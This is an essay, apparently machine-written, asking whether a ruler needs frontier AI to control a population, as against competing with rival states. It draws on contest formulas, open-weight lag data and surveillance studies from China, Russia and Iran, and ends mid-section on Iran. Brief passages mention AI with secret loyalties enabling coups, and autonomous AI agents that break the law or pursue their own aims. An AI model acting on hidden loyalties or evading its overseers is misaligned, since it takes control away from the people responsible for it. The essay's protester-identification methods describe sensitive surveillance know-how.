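# When AI power depends on being ahead: control of a population and rivalry between states

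## What rulers depend on at home and abroad

A government's power at home, or domestic control, is the ability to make the population comply and to stop it from removing the ruler. Its power abroad is the ability to prevail over other states, or at least to hold them off. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects both. Police use it to pick faces out of a crowd, armies use it to find targets, and the newest general systems, which work from written instructions, do a growing share of the work of clerks, analysts and programmers. But the obstacles a ruler faces at home differ from those abroad, and an AI system that helps overcome one set may be of little use against the other.

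### Soldiers, officials and workers

Every ruler needs other people to carry weapons, issue permits, collect taxes and run power stations, and any of these people can do the job slowly, badly or not at all.

In March 1920, a brigade of mutinous German troops marched into Berlin to make a nationalist official, Wolfgang Kapp, chancellor. The army's commanders refused to fire on fellow soldiers, and the elected government fled the city. Kapp held the capital but could not govern. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to pay out money on his authority, and a general strike cut off Berlin's trains, gas and water. He gave up after four days. The soldiers' refusal to obey had nearly brought down the elected government, and Kapp's government then fell because officials and workers would not cooperate with it.

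Soldiers, officials and workers can all put pressure on a ruler, but at different speeds. Soldiers who refuse orders have an immediate effect, because a ruler who cannot clear a protest may soon lose power. Officials seldom refuse outright. More often they lose the file, or hold the order for a legal opinion until the minister has moved on. Workers' leverage is the slowest and perhaps the broadest. They can strike or withhold taxes, and since most states depend largely on taxing what people earn and spend, either one eventually leaves less money for the police and the army.

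*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the influence people exert on purpose, such as by voting, striking or boycotting, from the influence they have simply because institutions cannot run without them. According to the paper, pay for labour in the United States has stayed at around 60 per cent of national output for over a century. A state that depends this much on its workers has its own reasons to keep them healthy, educated and more or less content. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people overlook the influence that comes from being needed because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

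Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide even while they depended on human labour. They claim only that a system that fails to support basic human needs eventually collapses. Even this claim needs qualifying. North Korea's government survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, and it kept the loyalty of its security services while much of the economy broke down.

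Groups also have far more leverage than individuals. A regiment that refuses to fire may change the government, but a conscript who refuses alone faces a court martial, so each soldier has reason to wait for the others. Rulers try to keep soldiers unsure of what the others will do by placing informers in the barracks and using a second armed force to watch the first.

A ruler needs some people much more than others. The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1741 that a Roman emperor might drive his subjects like beasts, but had to lead his own guards like men, by their opinion. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, sets out selectorate theory, which models this dependence. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in who rules, such as the voters in a democracy or the members of a single ruling party. The winning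 coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support a ruler must keep to stay in power.

A ruler with a limited budget can spend it on things that benefit everybody, such as roads and courts, or on private rewards for members of the coalition. Private rewards are the cheaper way to hold together a coalition of a few hundred. In a coalition of millions, the same money would give each member very little, so roads and courts buy more support. A small coalition within a large selectorate also tends to be loyal, because a member who defects to a challenger cannot count on a place in the challenger's coalition.

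Bueno de Mesquita has used King Leopold II of the Belgians to illustrate how a ruler's conduct depends on whose support he needs. In Belgium, Leopold needed parliament and the growing number of voters behind it, and his reign brought limits on child labour and a wider franchise. In the Congo, which he owned personally from 1885 to 1908, he needed a small body of officers and rubber agents. The agents were paid more for bringing in more rubber, and they took hostages and killed people to get it.

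Critics have disputed the statistics behind the theory, chiefly how to measure the size of a coalition and separate its effect from that of democracy in general. For thinking about AI, though, the useful part is asking whose support a ruler needs, which can be done for any regime without statistics. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to seize a state, starts from the premise that even dictators today need soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, which spreads power through society. According to Forethought, advanced AI could remove that need, and it names three dangers: AI staff loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

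If machines could do the guards' work, the ruler would have fewer guards to keep happy. How good the machines must be depends on the work. A foreign government's better machines would not change how many guards the ruler needs unless that government used them to interfere.

### Power between states

No police force protects states from each other. A government with a grievance against its neighbour can go to the United Nations, but the UN has no army of its own, and its most powerful members can veto action against themselves. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning only that no government stands above the states. Kenneth Waltz, who gave the idea its standard modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), argued that each state therefore has to look after its own safety, and so has to watch how its strength compares with that of other states.

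British naval policy before the First World War shows how the strength a state needs can depend on what its rivals have. From 1889 the government aimed at a fleet equal to the next two largest combined, so its target moved whenever France or Russia started building another ship. In 1906 the Royal Navy launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster and far more heavily armed than earlier battleships. Britain's older ships worked as well as before but lost much of their value. The launch also reduced Britain's lead, since Germany could now build ships of the new type from a nearly level start. Economists often model such a contest with a formula in which only the ratio between the two sides' efforts counts.

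Being ahead isn't all that matters, even between rival states. Two states that trade can both get richer, and Waltz's critics have long pointed out that governments often cooperate without anyone forcing them to. Small states rarely try to match large ones, and instead look for allies or make themselves hard to invade. Something similar is happening in AI. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as hoping that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. That may be a sound plan for prosperity, but it is less reassuring for a state that expects to fight an opponent with better weapons.

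### AI in December 2026

The United States and China dominate AI. Segal, who directs the digital policy programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, estimates that as of May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing power in AI chip clusters and China had 15 per cent. Companies do most of the development. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while Washington put roughly $3.3 billion into non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The three main American developers are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts these three with a changing group of dozens in China.

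The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems in existence at a given date, released or not. Outsiders can measure only the released ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led these on 3 December 2026, with a score of 368 on an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. Anthropic sells access to Claude but does not release the model's files. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's files without the developer's permission, and most of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

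Raschka measures how far an open-weight model lags by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before Raschka's count. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, and Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot released its files on 4 November. Llama 3.1 came out 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in early 2025, so the gap has neither closed nor widened steadily.

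Other measurements come out longer. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, similar to the gap in ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months in October. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put it at four to seven months for a model from June, down from six to ten in its earlier tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind. These groups used different tests on different models, so some spread is expected. Three to eight months is a fair reading of the lag behind released models. The leading companies may reach a given score privately well before they release anything, so the lag behind their best unreleased models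 must be longer, by an amount only they know.

The lag can also change, because followers stay close partly by drawing on the leaders. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, among China's resources, alongside the country's own chips, talent and data. If the United States stopped the smuggling, espionage and distillation, the gap could widen. The paper gives particular attention to distillation because it may matter a lot and looks comparatively fixable.

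A model several months behind can still do a great deal. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model for hacking, could produce working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. Anybody can copy an open-weight model's files, but running it for a whole ministry or army takes many chips, and the figures on computing power suggest that countries hold those very unevenly.

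The price of a given level of AI performance also falls over time. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated for Epoch AI how the lowest cost of reaching a given score changed on five tests of mathematics, science and games. It fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question; under 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by about 75-fold a year, and two years later the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold a year.

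Suppose a ministry would now pay $10 million a year for AI to read and sort every petition it receives. At the average rate, the annual cost would fall to about $770,000 after one year and $59,000 after two. At the slower rate, which fits a level of ability that is already two years old, it would fall to about $2.1 million after one year. These estimates are rough and probably too low, because a price per exam question leaves out failed attempts and the officials who check the results. Some of today's low prices may also reflect investors' willingness to cover losses, as readers of Roodman and Bye objected. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used a different collection of prices and found a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year.

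Staying at the frontier is getting more expensive, even as it gets cheaper to match last year's best models. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the recent progress on difficult tests has come only from using more expensive models.

If the lag and the price trend hold, a ruler of modest means will be able to download within a year AI roughly as good as what the leading companies sell today, and run it for much less money. Those companies will by then have something better. Whether the ruler needs the best AI available, or only AI that is good enough, depends on whether the ruler is competing with a rival state that has also upgraded or trying to control crowds and reluctant officials at home.

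## Absolute, relative and threshold capability

Absolute capability is what an AI system can do, measured against a task. Relative capability is how one actor's AI compares with a particular opponent's. A threshold is the level of absolute capability a system needs to do a given task well enough.

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Any budget smartphone could now do the same, as Fogelson, Brown and colleagues point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a study of when cheap AI models catch up with expensive ones. For a player who only wants to beat humans, the phone is far above the threshold, and a stronger program would add almost nothing. In a tournament against the best chess programs, the same phone would do badly despite having the same absolute capability, because the makers of those programs keep improving them.

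A threshold depends on the job as much as on the technology. Suppose a face-recognition system wrongly matches one in every thousand pairs of different faces. At an airport gate, where a camera compares each traveller with a single passport photo, that may be good enough. If the police compare one photo with ten million faces, the same system gives them about 10,000 false matches. They would need a false-match rate a thousand times lower to get that down to ten.

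Some tasks also have a ceiling, beyond which improvement hardly matters. By the early 2000s, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*), and a more accurate program would be of little use for sorting letters. Other tasks have no obvious ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so the AI's score cannot go above 100 per cent, and cheap models eventually come close to expensive ones. The other wants to hand over the longest job possible, and keeps benefiting from the most expensive model available.

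Fogelson and colleagues prove a general version of this for two developers whose computing power grows exponentially forever, one faster than the other. On any measure with an upper limit, the gap between their scores eventually shrinks towards zero, though it usually widens first. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power, which itself grows very slowly.

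Small gains in accuracy can matter even close to the ceiling of 100 per cent. A ministry that makes a hundred million decisions a year would make a million mistakes at 99 per cent accuracy and 100,000 at 99.9 per cent, a large difference if each mistake creates an angry citizen. But Fogelson and colleagues estimate that, under the usual relationship between computing power and performance, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much computing power in training. So whether a task has a threshold depends partly on how many errors the person in charge will accept.

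### What states want and what a capability does

Scholars of international relations use "absolute" and "relative" to describe gains rather than capability. A state that cares about absolute gains asks only whether an agreement would make it better off, while one that cares about relative gains also asks whether its partner would benefit more.

In the 1980s, liberal institutionalists argued that international institutions could help states cooperate even without a government above them. Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that they had misunderstood the obstacle to cooperation, because a state may turn down a deal that benefits it for fear of what its partner could later do with a larger gain. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) accepted that this fear can prevent cooperation between two states. But he found that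 it matters much less when there are more than two competitors, because a state that refuses a good deal with one rival may fall behind all the others.

*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) explains the disagreement by the constraints states face, not by differences in what they want. In Powell's model, states worry about relative gains when the losses from war are low enough that a partner could use its gains against them. When those losses are too high for war to be a serious option, the same states cooperate.

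That debate is about what states want or fear from a deal, whereas absolute and relative capability concern what a tool can do. A state's motives don't determine which kind of capability it needs. A government that wants only to be left alone still needs air defences good enough to stop its attacker's missiles, and better ones if the missiles improve. A government intent on outdoing its neighbours may still need only a modest AI system to catch tax cheats. Powell's explanation is the closest to the distinction used here, because it also traces competition to the situation states face.

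Economists and philosophers have a related idea, the positional good. Drissen's *A Losing Game* traces how its meaning has changed. The economist Fred Hirsch, who coined the term in 1976, used it for things in fixed supply, such as beachfront houses and top jobs, which people can get only by being richer than others. In 2006 the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift applied it to anything whose value to its owner depends on how much of it other people have. By their definition a master's degree is positional, because employers value it less when every applicant has one, even though universities can award as many as they like.

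Brighouse and Swift's version suits AI better, since software is easy to copy. They point out that many goods are only partly positional. A house keeps out the rain whatever the neighbours build. Likewise, an AI system that translates police reports is useful however many other governments own one. But a system that finds weaknesses in an enemy's computer network becomes less useful once the enemy uses a similar system to fix them.

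Hirsch wrote that "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better". He called positional competition a zero-sum game, in which the winners gain exactly what the losers lose. Drissen argues that this is too strict for most real cases and prefers the term "win-lose", because one party's gain requires some loss to another but the amounts need not match. Arms races fit Drissen's description better than Hirsch's, because two states that spend heavily to stay level both lose the money.

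### A formula for contests

The ratio formula for contests comes from Gordon Tullock, who introduced it to study rent-seeking, meaning efforts to win favours from a government. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the same approach covers wars, lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns. If one side has strength A and the other strength B, then:

chance that A prevails = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

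The number m sets how much a difference in strength matters. When m is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. When m is close to zero, the odds are nearly even. As m grows, the stronger side becomes more certain to win.

Suppose that m = 2 and that a ruler has a strength of 1 against a population with a strength of 4. The units are arbitrary, since nobody knows how to measure a population's strength. The ruler's chance of prevailing is 1 / (1 + 16), or about 6 per cent. If AI raises the ruler's strength to 8 while the population stays at 4, the chance becomes 64 / (64 + 16), or 80 per cent. If the population also uses AI and doubles its strength to 8, the ruler's chance falls to 50 per cent.

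Two rival states usually both improve. If they start at 3 and 2, the stronger has a 69 per cent chance. If AI makes both eight times as strong, they stand at 24 and 16, and the chance is still 69 per cent. Other values of m change the size of these effects but not their direction:

| Ruler's strength | Population's strength | Ruler's chance, m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 6% | 0.4% |
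| 8 | 4 | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| 8 | 8 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 32 | 20% | 6% | 0.4% |

The same formula applies to a ruler controlling a population and to rival states. The ruler gains more from AI only because the population's capability does not improve. People in a crowd run no faster and hide no better than their grandparents did, just as human chess players have improved far more slowly than chess programs. In a contest, "absolute" capability therefore means capability relative to an opponent who does not keep pace. Capability is absolute in a stricter sense only for tasks without an opponent, such as reading handwriting.

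The formula also gives a threshold when the opponent's strength is fixed. With m = 2, a ruler who wants a 90 per cent chance of prevailing needs three times the population's strength, which is 12 against a population of 4. Doubling the ruler's strength to 24 raises the chance only to 97 per cent. But if the population doubles its strength to 8, the ruler needs 24 for a 90 per cent chance.

Hirshleifer thought that some contests might be decided by the difference between the two sides' strengths rather than the ratio. A's chance of winning is then 1 / (1 + e^(k(B − A))), where k plays the role of m. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest Functions* that the odds stay the same in the ratio version if both sides' strengths are multiplied by the same number, and in the difference version if the same amount is added to both.

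Under the difference version with k = 0.5, the state with a strength of 3 has a 62 per cent chance against the state with 2. After both have become eight times as strong, its chance is 98 per cent. So the claim that rivals who grow together keep the same chances depends on the ratio version. Under either version, the ruler gains on a population that stands still. With the difference version and the same k, the ruler's chance rises from 18 per cent to 88 per cent.

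Hirshleifer expected the ratio version to fit open battlefields where both sides have full information, and the difference version to fit contests with places to hide and poor information. Resistance to a government usually looks more like the second kind. Of the two, only the difference version allows one side to give up without a fight. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the side that values the prize at 400 commits about 66 units of effort, and the side that values it at 100 does best by committing none. Many people who would prefer a different government are in that position and don't resist. A ruler may therefore gain a lot from AI that makes resistance look hopeless, without ever using it against a crowd.

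Neither formula allows for attack and defence improving at different rates. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on hacking, reports a finding by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that extra investment tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little and the defender when both invest a lot. Equal growth could therefore still shift the odds between two states, or between a government and the people trying to break into its computers.

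### When a lag is only a delay

AI of a given capability level gets cheaper to train and use over time, so more people can reach that level. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the access effect. A given budget also buys a better model over time, which they call the performance effect.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with an imaginary "Capability X". The developers with the largest budgets reach it first, then a company with a mid-sized budget, and eventually an individual can afford it too. By then the largest developers have moved on to something better. The latecomers have therefore caught up if they need only Capability X, but they are still behind if they need to beat the largest developers.

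When a task requires only a threshold level of capability, being L months behind the leader delays a follower by L months and has no other effect. For example, if a follower reaches every level of capability six months after the leader, and the leader reaches the threshold in January, the follower can do the task from July, however far the leader has advanced by then.

In a contest between the two, a constant lag gives the leader a lasting advantage. If strength doubles every six months, a leader who is six months ahead is always twice as strong and, by the ratio formula with m = 2, always has an 80 per cent chance of prevailing. If strength doubles every three months, the same lead makes the leader four times as strong, with a 94 per cent chance. The best open-weight models lag the best released ones by roughly three to eight months, but to estimate the odds from that lag, one also needs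 to know how fast AI is improving and how much strength those improvements add.

This is why some people think a short lead could be decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued that a lead of only months could be enough if AI began to speed up its own development. He suggested that by the end of those months, the leader might have systems far beyond human ability while the follower had systems at about human level.

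Such a leader might have a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority so great that its holder could dominate all rivals. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025), it is usually assumed that an actor gains this advantage by controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI) while competitors do not. AGI here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. Reaching that threshold is not enough for a state whose rival has also reached it, because two states cannot both dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that even a clear winner of the race could dominate the losers completely.

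However, contests between states do not always depend on which side is ahead. Nuclear deterrence, for instance, may depend on reaching a threshold, since a state that could survive an attack and still retaliate has less need to match its enemy's arsenal.

Restricting exports of AI chips may only delay a country's progress, or it may leave that country at a lasting disadvantage. Fogelson and colleagues argue that where performance has an upper limit, such controls act as "a delay rather than a permanent ceiling", provided that the restricted country's hardware and methods keep improving. Where there is no upper limit, controls can keep a gap open.

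A delay can still be serious. A ruler who faces an uprising in March gets no help from a system that arrives in July.

### Why domestic control might not need a lead

If domestic control depends on thresholds, a ruler can be well behind the leading AI powers and still use AI to control the population. The argument for this has five premises:

1. The tasks of domestic control are fixed.
2. The population does not keep pace with the ruler's AI.
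3. AI good enough for the tasks spreads to rulers who did not develop it.
4. The AI obeys the ruler.
5. Outsiders do not interfere.

If all five premises hold, a ruler who is a year behind the leaders in AI crosses each threshold a year late and loses nothing else. Such a ruler doesn't need a lead over other states but still needs a large advantage over the population. The premises are meant to explain why that advantage is easier to get.

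The tasks involved in controlling a population stay the same from year to year. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) lists mass surveillance, predictive policing and the control of information among the main ways AI helps authoritarian governments. If a police force has a system that can identify who attended a meeting this year, that system will probably still be good enough for the same task next year.

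This premise can hold even if the threshold is very high. Replacing an entire police force presumably takes far better AI than helping one, but a ruler can wait for it. The premise fails if the threshold keeps rising with the frontier. For example, a government that wants to remove forged videos of its leader needs better detection software every year if the forgeries keep improving. The threshold would also keep rising if people tolerated the ruler only while the economy grew, and growth depended on companies that had to compete with foreign companies using the best AI. In both cases a ruler who stopped upgrading would slowly lose control.

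**The population does not keep pace.** This premise can hold even if people have some AI. In the ratio formula with m = 2, a ruler with a strength of 8 keeps at least an 80 per cent chance as long as the population's strength stays at 4 or below. The premise would be false if the population gained strength about as fast as the ruler, for example by using AI to organise, hide or break into government systems. A group of generals or ministers with the same software as the ruler could do this more easily than a crowd.

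A ruler's own investment in AI might help their opponents. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a cybersecurity contest in which attackers gain partly by degrading the defender's AI, and they gain more when the defender has deployed more of it. A ruler who ran the police, the courts and the payment system through one AI system would give opponents a very attractive target.

The population might also get stronger without any AI of its own. According to *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), AI will in the long run make authoritarian states less secure, partly because it will leave more citizens out of work and disaffected. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with sufficiently advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down before it puts real pressure on the government. Both could happen, since unemployment could make more people willing to protest while surveillance left them fewer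 ways to do so. The premise depends on which effect is larger.

**The technology spreads.** So far prices have fallen quickly and followers have stayed within months of the leaders. This premise would be false if leading developers stopped releasing models that others could copy or learn from, or if their governments denied other countries the chips needed to train and run such models. Developers have already become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training data in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023.

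Secrecy alone might only slow the spread of a capability. Fogelson and colleagues find that followers still catch up on tasks with a ceiling, as long as the progress everyone shares does not stop completely. But catching up could take decades, which may be longer than a ruler has. A ruler who rents a model from a foreign company also loses the capability if the company closes the account.

**The AI obeys.** Replacing soldiers and police with AI helps a ruler only if the AI is more obedient than they were. Its developer might have trained it to refuse to help with repression, or somebody else might secretly control it. It might also pursue aims of its own. *Algorithmic A-Legality* stresses that autonomous AI agents could break the law and undermine the regime, and that efforts to align them with the regime's values would have only limited success.

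Better AI does not solve this problem and may make it worse, since a highly capable system that disobeys can do more damage than a weak one. A lead could still matter indirectly. If only the leading developers learned how to make powerful systems reliably obedient, a ruler who lagged behind them might have AI that was capable enough for the work but too risky to put in charge of it.

**Outsiders do not interfere.** So far the population has been the ruler's only opponent. A foreign government could strengthen the population by giving dissidents secure ways to communicate, or by breaking into the surveillance system and switching it off. In the example with m = 2, if foreign help adds 8 to the population's strength of 4, the ruler's chance falls from 80 per cent to about 31 per cent. *Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that states can no longer assume their borders will keep AI out completely,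 however powerful their security agencies are.

Another state can also help the ruler, for example by selling and maintaining a complete policing system. That makes the threshold easier to reach, but it gives the supplier a way to interfere later. If the foreign government is hostile and its AI keeps improving, the ruler can no longer rely on a system that was good enough when it was installed. The ruler would then need AI that keeps up with a rival state's to control the population, just as they would to fight a war.

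## Surveillance and censorship with mature technology

Most of the tools that governments use against protesters are older than the current generation of AI. Mobile operators have recorded phones' locations for decades, China began building its internet filters around 2000, and by 2018 police could buy software that picked out faces in a moving crowd. A government that can control its population with such tools doesn't need the latest AI for that purpose. The evidence mostly supports this, but also suggests the tools are better at finding people who took part in an uprising than at stopping one.

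### From a protest to an arrest

Police who want to arrest people after a protest have to find out who was there. Face-recognition software finds each face in a picture and turns it into a list of numbers, so that two photos of the same person produce similar lists. It compares that list with those made from identity-card photos and returns the closest matches. Officers can search live video or footage stored months ago.

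Police can also identify people by their phones. A phone that is switched on keeps registering with nearby masts, and the operator records which mast it used and when. Many countries make people show identification to buy a SIM card, so police can find out whose phones were near a square at a given hour. In January 2014, people close to street fighting in Kyiv received a text message that read, "Dear subscriber, you are registered as a participant in a mass disturbance." The crowds stayed, and President Viktor Yanukovych fled the country a month later.

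Face matches and phone records are much more useful together than separately. Suppose that, in a city of five million, a face search returns 100 possible matches for a protester in a photo, one of them correct, and phone records show that 20,000 people, or one resident in 250, were near the protest. If the 99 wrong matches live all over the city, on average fewer than one of them would have been near the protest by chance. Police can therefore identify the protester even with a mediocre face-recognition system, unless the protester left the phone at home. Mistakes will still put some innocent people in custody.

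Some useful tools for controlling a population involve no AI. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) describes how Chinese police linked their databases to ticket offices. When someone on a police list booked a journey to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. Xu also describes how Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela distributed a list of several million voters who had tried to remove Chávez from office in 2004. Voters on the list later earned about 5 per cent less.

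Internet filtering relies on equipment that inspects traffic as it passes through an operator's network, a technique called deep packet inspection. Governments use it to block foreign messaging apps or record who uses them. If people move to a domestic app, its owner can hand their messages to the police.

A complete internet shutdown makes it harder for protesters to agree on a meeting place, warn each other or send out videos of what soldiers have done. But it also deprives the government of information, such as protesters' names. In a 2020 study of killings by the Syrian government, the political scientist Anita Gohdes found that the government killed more selectively where people had good internet access, and more indiscriminately where they did not.

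Russian police have used these methods against people who were neither organisers nor violent. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of the ride on the messaging app Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about $300. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used face recognition, and ruled that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression.

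Moscow has roughly 200,000 cameras. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and reported in 2023 that face recognition had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, police also used the technology to detain people on their way to demonstrations. One of the products involved is FindFace, from the Russian company NtechLab. *Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026) reports that Russian users of FindFace have tracked independent journalists and supporters of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

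### Face recognition and protest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, used records from across China to study whether face recognition leads to fewer protests, which individual arrests cannot show. They drew 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a global database of news reports, counting protests, public demands and threats. They compared these with 2,997,105 government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. About 28,000 of the contracts were between security agencies and face-recognition companies. One, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

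Police bought more face-recognition AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Standard deviation measures how much a number usually varies.

This pattern alone would not prove that unrest caused the purchases, since a fast-growing city might have more of both. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside anyone's control. With a statistical procedure, they picked the combinations from 18 weather measures that best predicted local unrest, mostly on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. Unrest that followed from the weather led to a larger rise in purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. When there was no unrest elsewhere, the weather did not predict purchases, so it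 probably didn't affect police budgets directly.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police bought the most face recognition technology where they had the most unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused protests. According to MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, the researchers acknowledged that they could not estimate the effect directly, so they tested whether weather that usually brings people onto the streets mattered less where the police already owned more of the technology.

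They found that one standard deviation more face-recognition AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras without the software made no difference, presumably because officers cannot watch them all.

Beraja and colleagues tested other explanations. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services had no clear effect on unrest, so the result probably doesn't come from well-run local governments that also favor technology. Past unrest did not change the effect of the weather. A year after buying face-recognition AI, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

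The evidence still has weaknesses. The news database may miss protests that censors kept quiet, and contracts show what police bought but not how they used it. The main estimate is also imprecise: its simplest version is statistically significant only by the loosest of the usual standards, although it meets a stricter one after an adjustment for population. Police departments that bought a lot of AI may also have improved in other ways that the tests did not detect.

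The study also covers local unrest in years when mainland China had no nationwide uprising, and Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI. In November 2022, crowds in several heavily monitored cities protested against Covid-19 restrictions. Police soon called and visited participants, some of whom believed officers had traced their phones. Surveillance helped the police afterwards but had not prevented the protests, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

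Even so, *AI-tocracy* is good evidence that local repression doesn't need frontier AI. Most of the software that Beraja and colleagues studied is at least seven years old, and the people it was used on are no harder to recognise now.

### More arrests and less welfare

Xu argues that surveillance should lead to more arrests. A ruler who can't tell committed opponents from people who merely grumble has to keep everyone fairly content, for example with welfare payments. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, it is cheaper to arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Surveillance could also reduce arrests, if people who know that the police are watching stay at home.

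Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police programme that began with population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. Its next phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in three waves completed in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Because some counties got these systems before others, Xu could compare how arrests and spending changed in counties with and without them.

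After the first phase, local security spending rose by an extra 4 to 12 per cent in areas that had finished their systems. In counties with cameras, police arrested about 0.1 more political activists per county per year. The average was only 0.13, so arrests nearly doubled. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in the areas with surveillance. This shortfall was about 60 per cent larger than the extra security spending, so local governments had not simply moved money from one budget to the other.

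In Xu's data, surveillance increased arrests and replaced some welfare. That fits selectorate theory, in which rulers spend on the public when they need its support. It is also compatible with Beraja and colleagues' results, since arresting organisers early could leave fewer protests to police later.

Xu's arrest figures come from 4,531 detentions over 12 years, in a database kept by a US congressional commission. The database misses many arrests in China. Xu's method accounts for lasting differences between counties in how often arrests become known, but not for changes in this rate that coincided with the arrival of the cameras.

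By 2017 the counties with and without cameras had similar numbers of political prisoners. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from surveillance, but the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Chen and Zhan's later study, *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, points towards people adapting. They argue that constant monitoring in China makes people follow rules in daily life, but that the effect fades as people get used to it and reconsider the risks of disobeying.

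If people adapt, the same cameras become less useful over time and the threshold for control rises. But the threshold rises only as fast as people learn new habits, which is much slower than AI improves.

### Iran, December 2025 and January 2026

Iran is a harder test because its government faced a national uprising and bought much of its technology abroad. In August 2019 NtechLab authorised an Iranian start-up to install its FindFace software. Abdelilah and Métézeau obtained contracts showing that the software then spread through front companies to the intelligence ministry and the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime.

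The prices were low. A licence from November 2020 cost about €80,000 and covered searches of stored images and video among 100 million faces, each taking less than three seconds. A 2021 contract for live recognition on 200 cameras cost about €180,000, or €900 a camera. Neither licence had an expiry date. An Iranian source told Abdelilah and Métézeau that domestic products could not recognise moving faces in live video. Iran filled that gap with a Russian product that had been on sale for years.

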